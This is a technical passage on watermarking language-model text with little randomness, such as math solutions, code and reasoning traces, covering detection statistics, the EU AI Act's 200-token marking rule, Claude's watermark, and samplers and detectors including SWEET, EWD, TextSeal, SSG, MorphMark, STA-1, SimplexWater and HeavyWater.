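The table shows expected results of the plain Gumbel-max test for three texts: a 200-token mathematical solution, a 300-token function and a 10,000-token reasoning trace. Each result is the number of standard deviations by which the expected total exceeds the average for unwatermarked text. At the false-positive rate used earlier, one in a thousand, a text needs a result of about 3.09 for an even chance of detection.

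| Mean entropy | 200-token solution | 300-token function | 10,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.137 nats (minimum for the AIME traces) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 nats (plausible guess for the same traces) | 2.7 | 3.4 | 19 |
| 1 nat (roughly the news passages) | 9.1 | 11 | 65 |

The watermark is hard to detect in the short solution. Even if the solution has as much entropy as the plausible guess for AIME traces, the test catches only about one in three such solutions. At the minimum entropy figure, it catches a few in a hundred. A solution written after a reasoning trace may well have less entropy than the trace, because the model has already settled on a method and an answer.

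The function would need a mean entropy of about 0.28 nats for an even chance of detection. A program with a mean of 0.18 nats, the estimate for Lu and colleagues' low-entropy text, would reach only 2.0 standard deviations, well below the threshold.

The long trace reaches an even chance of detection at a mean entropy of just 0.048 nats, about a third of the minimum for the AIME traces. Even if it has only that minimum entropy and the detector must discard three quarters of its tokens as repeats, the expected total is still 4.4 standard deviations above average, assuming the remaining 2,500 tokens have the same mean entropy. At the minimum, a text needs about 1,200 scored tokens for an even chance of detection and perhaps 3,400 for a 95% chance.

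A trace is therefore easier to detect than a short solution mainly because it is longer. The AIME problems are hard, however, and a model may solve an easy problem in a few hundred tokens. A trace that short is no easier to detect than a written solution. These predictions assume unedited text and still need to be confirmed on real traces.

### The European 200-token rule

European regulators set their threshold for watermarking text by length alone. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect. The requirement starts on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency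 of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and four other independent experts.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The code acknowledges that these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long text, and allows companies to compensate by restricting the detector to verified experts. The glossary defines text under 200 tokens as "very short text", and this cutoff is expected to fall as methods improve, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. Most other content must have two kinds of marking, usually a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is also the only mark left to check when someone copies the words elsewhere.

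The 200-token threshold makes sense for prose. At 1 nat per token, a watermarked text of that length scores about nine standard deviations above the unwatermarked average. A mathematical solution of the same length must average 0.34 nats per token to have even a 50% chance of detection. The Act requires marking to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of different types of content. A company could reasonably argue that low entropy is one of those limitations, but the threshold does not vary with entropy.

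Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July exempt source code from the marking duty for a different reason. The duty is meant to protect people from being deceived about where content came from, and the Commission does not apply it to material intended for computers to run. The exemption also covers configuration files, database queries, and comments in ordinary language if they are an integral part of the code. The guidelines separately exempt short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, which would cover a bare numerical answer.

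Reasoning traces are largely exempt as well. In a paragraph about AI agents, the European Commission's guidelines list "reasoning and chain of thought" among the intermediate steps that providers do not have to mark. The case for exemption is weaker if a product displays the trace to users, because the guidelines generally justify such exclusions on the grounds that people do not see or act on the material. Of the three kinds of text, only a mathematical solution addressed to a reader clearly has to be marked. A developer that watermarks hidden traces is therefore probably doing so for its own purposes, such as detecting distillation.

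### Claude's watermark in practice

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and announced Claude's watermark in August. It applies the watermark worldwide to all text from supported models, including text from its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says the watermark is sparser in factual passages and generally in code, although comments in code can carry some of it. These comments are useful to a detector, even though European law doesn't require Anthropic to mark them.

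Proofreading can leave even less signal. If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the model has to reproduce nearly all of the user's words, and only the corrections can carry a watermark. The same limit should apply when a programmer asks a model to fix one line of a long program and return the whole file, even if the output has thousands of tokens, because almost all of them are copied.

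Sampling settings are another limitation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models and warns that six of the older ones may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting. (Top-k keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens.) The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Low entropy could explain the problem when a user lowers these settings, but the warning covers any change from the default, and a higher temperature increases entropy. Some of the unreliability probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models. Someone who collects text from one of them through Anthropic's programming interface can therefore weaken the evidence by changing a setting.

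## Detectors that discount near-certain tokens

A plain detector gives every token equal weight, so near-certain tokens add noise to the total but almost no signal. If the detector can estimate how uncertain the model was at each step, it can give near-certain tokens less weight.

### How much weighting can gain

Suppose the detector multiplies each token's Gumbel-max score by a weight w before adding the scores up. Each unwatermarked score has a variance of 1, so the noise in the total is √(Σw²). A watermarked token with entropy H adds about cH of signal, where c is between 0.645 and 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about

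cΣwH / √(Σw²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the entropies, and it then equals c√(ΣH²). With equal weights it is cΣH/√T. The length of text needed shrinks by the square of the improvement, which is

gain = (mean of H²) / (mean of H)².

If a fifth of the tokens have 1.5 nats of entropy each and the rest have none, the mean entropy is 0.3 and the mean of the squared entropies is 0.45. The gain is 0.45/0.09 = 5, so the number of tokens needed falls from the length law's 255 to 51. For texts this short, the bell-curve approximation underestimates the number needed. Exact gamma thresholds give about 285 and 80 tokens, a gain of 3.6.

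The gain comes entirely from differences in entropy between tokens, so entropy weights do nothing for a text made only of 99/1 choices. In reasoning traces, entropy varies widely. Suppose half the tokens have no entropy, 30% have 0.2 nats and 20% have 1.2, which roughly fits the AIME measurements. The mean is again 0.3 nats, and the gain is 3.3. A 200-token solution with this distribution would rise from 2.7 standard deviations above the unwatermarked average to 5.0, well past the 3.09 needed for an even chance of detection.

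The same argument holds for a green list, with the expected excess of green tokens in place of cH.

### SWEET: an entropy threshold

*Who Wrote this Code?* introduced the first such method for code in 2023, called SWEET (Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding). At each step, the software calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the entropy exceeds a threshold τ, the software applies a green list with a window of one token. Otherwise it samples from the model's own distribution, so near-certain tokens are neither watermarked nor damaged.

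The detector runs the model over the prompt and the text to recalculate each token's entropy, then calculates the usual green-list z-score from only the tokens whose entropy is above the threshold.

A higher threshold keeps fewer tokens, but those tokens carry more signal. In the low-entropy text that Lu and colleagues modelled, a threshold on spike entropy keeps only 24 of 200 tokens, but it raises the average spike entropy from 0.608 to 0.82 and the expected z-score from 1.0 to 2.2. If the threshold is too high, too few tokens are left. In SWEET's experiments, the AUC rose with the threshold at first and then fell.

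Those experiments used StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The table gives the best detection the researchers found when they allowed the watermark to reduce the number of solved problems by about a tenth. Fewer than 5% of human-written solutions raised a false alarm.

| | HumanEval solved | HumanEval detected | MBPP solved | MBPP detected |
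|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Green list | 29.6% | 40.2% | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| SWEET | 32.6% | 83.5% | 33.8% | 59.0% |

These were large improvements on very short texts. The human solutions to the Python problems average 57 tokens. Detectors that look for machine-written text without relying on a watermark did little better than guessing on the same problems.

The threshold is SWEET's weak point. Values from 0.3 to 1.2 nats suited StarCoder, but the researchers had to search between 0.01 and 0.2 for a version trained to follow instructions, because its entropies were lower. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore exclude nearly everything another model writes. A hard cutoff also treats a token just above it the same as one with several times the entropy.

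### EWD: a weight for every token

Lu and colleagues removed the threshold in 2024 with entropy-based watermark detection, or EWD. The sampler applies an ordinary green list to every token, and only the detector changes. Each token's weight W is its spike entropy minus the lowest value spike entropy can take. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a 50/50 choice gets a weight of 0.156 and a 99/1 choice gets 0.007. The detector adds up the weights of the green tokens and calculates

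z = (ΣW over green tokens − γΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)ΣW²).

For the modelled low-entropy text, Lu and colleagues calculate that SWEET's detector misses 42% of watermarked texts and EWD misses 33%, compared with 84% for the plain count.

They also ran all three detectors on the same green-list programs from StarCoder, which separates the benefit of better detection from the benefit of SWEET's gentler marking. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the plain count detected 11.5% of the MBPP programs, SWEET's detector 40.9% and EWD 56.7%. On HumanEval, they detected 33.1%, 45.5% and 46.6%. The gap between SWEET's detector and EWD on HumanEval is only one or two programs. The 1% threshold also depends on one or two human solutions on such a small benchmark, so small differences mean little. On news text, the plain count already detected 98.5% or more, so weighting could improve detection very little.

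EWD works on any green-list text, including text generated before EWD was introduced. It does not prevent any damage the green list does to programs, since the sampler still boosts green tokens at near-certain steps.

### TextSeal: weights with a calibrated p-value

Sander and colleagues brought continuous weights to Gumbel-max in TextSeal, in 2026. A token with entropy H gets the weight

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min),

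where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the text. The most uncertain token counts ten times as much as the most certain one. The floor of 0.1 costs little. In the example where a fifth of the tokens carry all the entropy, these weights achieve a gain of 4.8 out of a possible 5.

Weighting complicates the p-value. An unweighted total follows a gamma distribution exactly, but a weighted total does not, and the exact formula is numerically unstable. The detector instead uses the gamma distribution with the right mean and variance. Its scale θ and shape k are

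θ = vΣw² / Σw and k = (Σw)² / (vΣw²),

where v is the variance of one token's unweighted score. With a single key, v is 1. TextSeal switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers, and its detector adds 90% of a token's score under the main key to 10% of its score under the other. That makes v equal to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The choice of distribution matters because a few heavily weighted tokens dominate the total. For example, if a text has 200 tokens with a single key, 40 of them at 1.5 nats and the rest at zero, the expected watermarked total is 6.0 standard deviations above the unwatermarked average. A bell curve gives a p-value of about one in a billion and the matched gamma distribution gives about one in 4 million, while the true value is about one in 1.5 million. Even the gamma approximation therefore slightly overstates the evidence this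 far into the tail. TextSeal's nominal false-positive rates held on Wikipedia passages, which are prose. The weights in mathematics or code could be more uneven, so extremely small p-values there deserve some caution.

To measure the benefit of weighting, Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B answer general questions in up to 400 tokens of prose. They report −log₁₀ p, which is 3 for a p-value of one in a thousand and 6 for one in a million.

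| Source of the entropies | Median −log₁₀ p | Time per token | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 4.8 | 0.007 ms | none |
| Compressed 0.8-billion-parameter proxy | 6.2 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| The full 27-billion-parameter model | 8.2 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

The full model's entropies made the median p-value about 2,500 times smaller, and the proxy's made it about 25 times smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the proxy achieved two fifths of the full model's improvement while using less than 3% of the memory. The answers were ordinary prose, so these figures don't show how well a small proxy works on mathematics or code.

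Weights proportional to entropy are ideal in theory but depend on accurate entropy estimates. When Sander and colleagues looked for the watermark in a student model trained on TextSeal's output, raw entropy weights did no better than equal weights, and weighting by the square root of rescaled entropy did best. They suggest that steeper weights give too much influence to noisy tokens with extreme entropies.

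TextSeal can also discount whole stretches of a document. It tests overlapping windows of 64 tokens, 128 tokens and so on, and selects the one with the lowest p-value. A 10,000-token document has about 600 such windows, so the detector multiplies that p-value by 600 to correct for the number of tests. In one experiment, 400 watermarked tokens were placed in a single block in Wikipedia text. The whole-document test stopped detecting them once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, while the search still reached a p-value below one in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens. When the researchers split the 400 tokens into five fragments in an 8,000-token document, the fragments were too short for the search to work well. The search should therefore help with a long explanation inside a program, but much less with scattered one-line comments.

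### When the detector lacks the prompt or the model

Unlike a plain detector, every weighted detector needs the model's entropy at each token, which depends on everything the model had read, including the prompt. If a solution begins by restating the numbers in a problem, those digits are nearly certain given the prompt. A detector that estimates entropy without the prompt treats almost any digit as possible, so it gives high weights to tokens that carry no signal.

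Bad entropy estimates make watermarks harder to detect but don't cause false accusations. If someone wrote a text without the key, its keyed scores are independent of the weights, as long as the weights were also computed without the key. The variance formulas above therefore hold however bad the estimates are.

Detection can still fall sharply without the original prompt. In *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested EWD on watermarked GSM8K solutions at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 52.6% of them when given the original questions, but 11.6% when given a generic prompt instead, which was not much more than the plain count detected. The missing prompt mattered less in longer texts, presumably because later tokens depend more on what the model has already written. Long reasoning traces should therefore be less affected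 than short solutions.

A developer that tests text for its own watermark has the model but may not want to run it on millions of documents. An outside investigator usually lacks the model, and sharing it risks a leak. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well detection works when smaller StarCoder models supply the entropies for text from the 15.5-billion-parameter version. The table shows the share of watermarked programs detected at a false positive rate below 5%.

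| Source of the entropies | EWD, HumanEval | EWD, MBPP | SWEET, HumanEval | SWEET, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 15.5 billion | 78.0% | 67.8% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| Proxy, 3 billion | 77.8% | 60.2% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| Proxy, 1 billion | 74.5% | 56.7% | 61.5% | 48.7% |

On HumanEval, SWEET lost far more detection performance than EWD with the smallest proxy. A small error in the entropy estimate changes a token's weight in EWD only slightly, but near SWEET's threshold it can remove a marked token from the count or add an unmarked one.

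Gu and colleagues replaced the proxy with a much smaller predictor of 130 million parameters. In this predictor, an existing text-embedding model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to predict whether the next token's entropy will exceed a threshold. They trained the network on MBPP solutions labelled with StarCoder's true entropies. Depending on the threshold, 81% to 87% of its predictions were correct on new MBPP problems and 67% to 76% on HumanEval. Most tokens in code have low entropy, so always predicting low entropy might not be much less accurate.

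The predictor works better than its accuracy suggests because the sampler uses it too. When it wrongly labels a token as uncertain, the sampler marks that token and the detector counts it. With the predictor in both places, the system detected 78.7% of HumanEval programs and 53.4% of MBPP programs, close to SWEET's rates with the original model. The predictor has 99% fewer parameters than the original model, but it saved little time. A full HumanEval run took 100 seconds, compared with 111 for SWEET, 119 for EWD and 56 for the plain count.

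A detection rate for code is not very informative without the number of programs that still work. On MBPP, an ordinary green list with a strong boost had a higher detection rate than any of the entropy-based methods, at 71.8%. But the model solved only 24.2% of the problems with it, compared with 29% to 32% under the entropy-based methods.

The same system chooses an entropy threshold for each text by comparing green-token counts at several candidate thresholds. Gu and colleagues argue that this leaves the false-positive rate unchanged because the z-score has the same distribution at every threshold. That holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but if a detector tried five thresholds and kept the most favourable result, a nominal rate of 2.3% could rise to as much as 11%. Such a detector would need a correction like TextSeal's.

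Weighting also makes a watermark easier to remove from code. A large share of a program's uncertain tokens are in variable names, which a user can change without affecting what the program does. *Who Wrote this Code?* reports that SWEET's AUC fell to about 80% when every variable was renamed.

### Entropy is not the same as evidence

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token was before the model chose it. Huang and colleagues object that a detector should take into account which token the model then chose. Suppose a red token has a probability of 99%, but the text contains a green token instead. This is unlikely without a watermark and much more likely with one, yet entropy weighting nearly ignores it because the step had low entropy.

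Their detector scores each token by how much the watermark changed its probability. If the green tokens had a combined probability g before the boost, the boost multiplies a green token's probability by e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)g) and a red token's by 1 / (1 + (e^δ − 1)g). The score is the logarithm of that factor:

score = δ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) for a green token, and −ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) for a red one.

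With δ = 2, the scores at three kinds of step are as follows.

| Step | Score if green appears | Score if red appears |
|---|---|---|
| 99% token is red | +1.97 | −0.03 |
| 50/50 choice between green and red | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 99% token is green | +0.004 | −2.00 |

With this detector, a green token that replaces a red token of 99% probability counts about three and a half times as much as a green token chosen when green and red were equally likely. Under EWD, it counts about a twentieth as much as that equally likely token. When the near-certain token appears as expected, its score is close to zero whatever its colour, so the detector still discounts it.

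The new score helps most where entropy weighting fails. In a text made entirely of 99/1 steps, entropy weighting does no better than the plain count, which needs about 7,700 tokens for a 50% chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The new score needs only about 320. Almost all of its evidence comes from green tokens replacing red favourites, which happens about 1.8 times per 100 tokens with the watermark and 0.25 times without it. Lattimore's alternative score for Gumbel-max uses rare, strong evidence in a similar way.

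This calculation assumes that unwatermarked text follows the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption when they prove that no other detector catches more watermarked text at a given false-positive rate. But people often write tokens to which the model gave low probability. Such a token is as likely to score about +2 as −2, which leaves the average near zero but makes the total noisier. Thresholds therefore have to come from samples of human writing, or from rescoring the same text with thousands of random keys and counting how often they match the real key's score. Rescoring requires no further runs of the model.

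In the experiments, the researchers set thresholds on human-written answers, so the measured gains do not depend on the assumption. DeepSeekMath generated the GSM8K solutions and StarCoder2 generated the programs; both models have 7 billion parameters. All the experiments used an ordinary green list. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Plain count | EWD | New score | EWD, no prompt | New score, no prompt |
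|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.0% | 52.6% | 91.0% | 11.6% | 27.3% |
| HumanEval | 10.9% | 44.5% | 63.9% | 24.6% | 29.8% |
| MBPP | 8.0% | 35.1% | 43.6% | 17.1% | 28.9% |

The objection is clearly right, at least for green lists. The new score beat entropy weights on all three sets of problems, with and without the prompt, and takes about as long to compute, because both methods run a model over the text once. The improvement was small when the text had high entropy. On GSM8K solutions by the older Llama 2 model, EWD caught 90.4% and the new score caught 91.0%. But the new score depends more on accurate probabilities. Without the question, its detection rate on DeepSeekMath's solutions fell from 91.0% to 27.3%, so it suits a school that set the exam better than someone who finds a solution online without its question.

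A practical version for Gumbel-max would need a limit on how far a single token can lower the total score. When the sampler picks a token with probability p, the distribution of its keyed number R implies a score of −ln p + (1/p − 1) ln R. If an editor then inserts a word to which the model gave a probability of 1%, its R is random and its average score is −94, which could cancel the evidence from an entire solution. A green list already has a limit, since no token can score below −δ.

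### Counting repeated contexts once

Detectors have to skip repeated strings because all these p-values are calculated as if the tokens' scores were independent. If the same token follows the same window five times, it gets the same score five times, and the detector counts a score that was high by chance as five independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose an unwatermarked program has 300 tokens made up of 60 distinct combinations of window and token, each occurring five times. The detector is calibrated for a variance of 300 in the unweighted Gumbel-max total, but the true variance is 60 × 5² = 1,500. A threshold meant to flag one unwatermarked text in a thousand would flag about one in 13 programs like this.

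Sander and colleagues follow Fernandez and colleagues in counting each combination of window and token only once. A different token after the same window has its own keyed number and still counts. With TextSeal's three-token window, repeats are rare in ordinary prose but much more common in a program that opens several loops in the same way, or in a derivation that copies most of an equation from one line to the next. They are more common still with a one-token window, as in SWEET. The code experiments avoided inflated false-positive rates by setting their thresholds on human-written programs, which also contain repeats, but a detector that reports a p-value for a single program has to remove repeats.

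Removing repeats reduces the signal by a smaller fraction than it reduces the token count. Once an expression has appeared in a derivation, the model can usually predict its next appearance, so later copies are mostly near-certain tokens that a weighted detector would have discounted anyway. The first copy generally has the most entropy, so it makes sense to keep that one.

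## Samplers designed for low entropy, and the limits they meet

Even a better detector can only use the evidence that the sampler put into the text, and an ordinary green list puts in less than it could. At a 50/50 step, its boost has no effect half the time, and at a 99/1 step, most of its signal comes from errors. Several research groups have therefore redesigned the sampler.

### Splitting the likely tokens evenly

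*SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) splits the vocabulary so that both the green and red lists contain likely tokens. It sorts the vocabulary by logit and pairs neighbouring tokens, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The key then determines which token in each pair is green and which is red. The two most likely tokens therefore always get different colours, whereas a random split gives them the same colour half the time.

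The split is most uneven when the likelier token of every pair lands on the same side. The two sides then differ in probability by p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄ + …, which is at most p₁, the top token's probability. Before the boost, the green tokens' total probability is therefore between (1 − p₁)/2 and (1 + p₁)/2. If p₁ is 0.5, that range is 25% to 75%. If p₁ is 0.99, it is 0.5% to 99.5%, so the pairing barely limits how uneven the split can be.

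With δ = 2, SSG raises the expected green share at a 50/50 step from 0.69 to 0.88, so the length needed for z = 4 falls from 110 tokens to 28. An ordinary green list can't match this with any boost, because its share at such steps can't exceed 0.75. SSG has less of an advantage at 99/1 steps. If one rival token has the whole 1%, the required length falls from about 14,000 tokens to 3,500, but the sampler departs from the leading token 3.5 times per 100 tokens instead of 2.3. An ordinary green list with δ = 2.75 would give the same signal with 3.9 departures per 100 tokens.

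The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, with the original prompts.

| | Plain count, random split | Plain count, SSG | EWD, random split | EWD, SSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.0% | 39.0% | 32.9% | 50.6% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37.8% | 58.7% | 57.4% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B | 41.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
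| GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B | 63.6% | 89.4% | 74.2% | 99.2% |

The number of problems solved was close to the number solved with an ordinary green list, which was usually lower than without a watermark. Balancing only the top two tokens and splitting the rest at random gave most of the improvement.

However, the detector must also rank the tokens, so even a plain count now needs the model and, ideally, the prompt. With a generic prompt, SSG still raised the plain count's detection rate on DeepSeekMath's solutions from 41.7% to 81.8%, but it lowered EWD's rate from 92.4% to 86.4% on those solutions and from 43.3% to 28.0% on Qwen's HumanEval programs. Oddly, EWD alone did better on these programs with the generic prompt than with the real one, so differences of ten points on this benchmark deserve little weight.

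WaterMod ranks and groups tokens in a similar way to SSG but colours all the groups alike. An earlier related scheme in *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs* (2023) used a proxy model's probabilities to balance the split.

### Boosting only where green tokens are plausible

*MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the random split but changes the boost. If green tokens have total probability g, the sampler moves a fraction r of the red tokens' probability, 1 − g, to the green tokens. A constant δ does not directly control r. MorphMark keeps r practically zero when g is below a threshold and increases it with g above that threshold.

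When a near-certain token is red, g is tiny, so the sampler leaves the token alone. When it is green, r is large, but almost no red probability is left to move. MorphMark avoids the errors that an ordinary green list makes at such steps, but loses most of the signal that came with them. At a 99/1 step, the expected green share can't exceed 0.5025, so a text made only of such steps would need at least 640,000 tokens to reach z = 4. Any benefit has to come from stronger boosts at steps where the next token is less certain.

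The justification is a theorem about an objective that adds the similarity between the original and altered distributions to ω times the probability gained by green tokens relative to red ones. For any weight ω, the best r increases with g. With ω = 0.5, the best r is 0.89 when g is close to 1 and still 0.75 when g is close to 0, so the theorem does not imply that r should fall to zero. The cutoff is a separate design decision, and a sensible one for code, where a single wrong token can do more harm than a similarity measure reflects.

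MorphMark did better than the earlier methods on both measures when tested on HumanEval with the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2. Detection rates are again at a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Detected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 25.0% |
| SWEET | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| EWD | 85.4% | 20.7% |
| MorphMark, plain count | 87.8% | 23.8% |
| MorphMark, EWD's detector | 92.1% | 23.8% |

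These detection rates are far higher than those in the SSG experiments on the same benchmark, where EWD detected 32.9%. Part of the gap may depend on whether comments and explanations are counted as part of the program. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that g was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 even for MBPP and GSM8K, which they attribute to the comments and explanations that chat-trained models add to their code. In a program without such prose, most values of g were near 0 or 1 and the watermark was weak. They acknowledge that the method nearly stops working when entropy is extremely low.

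### Drawing a second time

Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*, removed the boost. Their sampler, STA-1, draws a token from the model's distribution and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the sampler draws once more and keeps the second token whatever its colour. This rule is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, so the scheme is distortion-free.

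STA-1 raises the chance of a green token from g to g + (1 − g)g. Averaged over random splits with half the vocabulary green, the gain is (1/4)(1 − Σp²). One round of a tournament gives the same signal, so STA-1 needs as much text for detection as a single round does.

In return, any single key has a smaller effect under STA-1. When two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the leading token keeps a probability of at least 98% however the tokens are coloured. Under Gumbel-max, one key in a hundred makes the unlikely token certain. Averaged over keys, both rules choose the unlikely token 1% of the time. But if that token causes an error, a programmer who repeats the request with the same key and prompt gets the same error from Gumbel-max and usually not from STA-1. Mao and colleagues prove that the leading token's probability varies less across keys under STA-1 than under three other distortion-free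 schemes.

Detection on HumanEval was poor for all the distortion-free schemes tested. With a threshold of z = 2, STA-1's AUC was about 68%, compared with 96% on news text. A biased extension of STA-1 draws up to 16 times at uncertain steps and keeps the two-draw rule elsewhere. Its AUC was 76.4%, close to the 77.5% of a green list with δ = 2, and it reduced the model's success rate much less. Given ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 47.6% of them with the extension, 37.2% with the green list and 53.7% without a watermark.

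### SimplexWater: scores from an error-correcting code

All these schemes take the detector's scores as given. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, asked which scores would be best. In their setting, the key and context produce a number s at each step, equally likely to be any value from 1 to k. A fixed table assigns every token x a score f(x, s), and the detector averages the scores. Given s, the sampler draws the token from an adjusted distribution P(x | s). To make the watermark distortion-free, these distributions must average out to the model's own probabilities over all values of s.

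The researchers then look for the largest signal that the sampler can guarantee:

max over f, min over p, max over P(x | s) of (mean score with the watermark − mean score without it).

The designer chooses the score table first. The minimum is then taken over model distributions p whose top token has a probability of at most λ, which gives the worst distribution for that table. Finally, the sampler is optimized for that distribution. The analysis covers values of λ from 0.5 up to 1 because the top token usually has a probability of at least 50% in real text. In code completions by Llama 2, this was true at 93% of steps.

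The sampler solves an optimal transport problem. It divides each token's probability among the values of s so that each value receives a total of 1/k and the average score is as high as possible. Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method, finds an approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they add up to the required totals.

For scores of 0 and 1, the worst distribution has just two possible tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The sampler can raise the score only at values of s where the two tokens score differently, so the designer wants every pair of rows in the table to differ in many places. Designers of error-correcting codes want the same thing, so that a message with a few corrupted digits still resembles the original more than any other. The number of places in which two rows differ is their Hamming distance. SimplexWater takes its rows from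 the simplex code, in which all pairs are equally far apart. For four tokens, the code is:

| Token | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 90% and C 10%. The sampler writes C only when s = 2, the one value at which C scores 1 and B scores 0. That value comes up a third of the time, so writing C in 30% of those cases keeps its overall probability at 10%. The mean score rises from 0.667 to 0.767.

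Tsur and colleagues calculate the guaranteed signal as (1 − λ) times the smallest Hamming distance, divided by k. The classical Plotkin bound limits how far apart m rows can all be, and the simplex code reaches that limit. Its guaranteed signal is therefore m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1)), or about (1 − λ)/2 for a large vocabulary. They conclude that no table of 0s and 1s can guarantee more.

Small tables contradict both the guarantee and the claim that no table can beat it. For the four tokens above, the guaranteed signal is 0.067 when λ is 0.9. But if the model gives A 90% and B 10%, the sampler's best option is to write B only when s is 1 or 3. That raises the mean score from 0.067 to 0.100, a signal of 0.033. The signal falls short because A can never score. With A removed, every remaining pair gives a signal of 0.10, which exceeds 0.075, the formula's maximum for any three-token table. With a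 large vocabulary, the shortfall in the guarantee is negligible, since even the worst pair gives close to (1 − λ)/2.

For most token pairs in a large vocabulary, SimplexWater's signal is 0.25 at a 50/50 step and 0.01 at a 99/1 step. Detection takes a quarter as many tokens as with STA-1 or one tournament round, but that is still 40,000 tokens when every step is 99/1.

### HeavyWater: scores with a heavy tail

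Rare, large scores can do better when one token dominates. Suppose each token scores a point for about 1% of the values of s, independently of other tokens. At a 99/1 step, the sampler can write the unlikely token exactly when it scores and the likely one does not. Over 1,600 tokens, unwatermarked text would score about 16 points by chance, with a standard deviation of 4, while watermarked text would score about 32. SimplexWater needs 25 times as many tokens to separate the two as clearly.

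The drawback is that when two tokens are about equally likely, both usually score zero, so the sampler can't favor either. Detection in this case still takes 1,600 tokens, compared with 64 for SimplexWater. To work well on real text, scores have to vary enough to separate two evenly matched tokens and occasionally be very large.

HeavyWater draws its scores from a continuous distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The theory concerns the difference Δ between the scores of two tokens. As k grows, the signal approaches

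∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − λ to 1,

where Q(u) is the value that Δ stays below with probability u. Since Δ is symmetric around zero, the integral from λ to 1 gives the same result. At a 99/1 step, only the largest 1% of differences matter. The sampler saves the unlikely token for the moments when its score most exceeds the favourite's, and a heavier tail makes those moments worth more.

Gumbel-max is a special case, with scores drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The integral then equals the entropy of the choice, which is 0.056 at a 99/1 step. Other distributions can give a larger signal when all scores are rescaled to the same variance. The gamma distribution had the largest signal in theory, but the researchers chose the lognormal because it worked best in practice. The theory covers only the worst two-token distribution, and real text contains many others.

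The table compares these rules by the number of tokens needed for the expected total score to reach four standard deviations, assuming that all steps are alike and a plain detector adds up the scores.

| Sampler | 50/50 choices | 99/1 choices | Distortion-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 110 | 14,000 | no |
| SSG, δ = 2 | 28 | 3,500 | no |
| STA-1 | 256 | 163,000 | yes |
| SimplexWater, most pairs | 64 | 40,000 | yes |
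| Gumbel-max | 64 | 6,900 | yes |
| One point in about 1% of cases | 1,600 | 1,600 | yes |

In the coding experiments, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters completed programs from the LCC dataset. With Mistral-7B, HeavyWater gave stronger detection than Gumbel-max and the other distortion-free schemes, and SimplexWater beat the green list at every level of distortion. In Llama 2, replacing a green list with these schemes while keeping the same method of hashing previous tokens raised the typical value of −log₁₀ p by up to 250%. A 250% increase would turn a p-value of one in a hundred into one in ten million.

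Gumbel-max is a much stronger baseline than the green list, and HeavyWater outperformed it only slightly on other tasks. The table gives −log₁₀ p for four sets of prompts answered in ordinary language.

| | Gumbel-max | HeavyWater | SimplexWater | Green list, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 8.0 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
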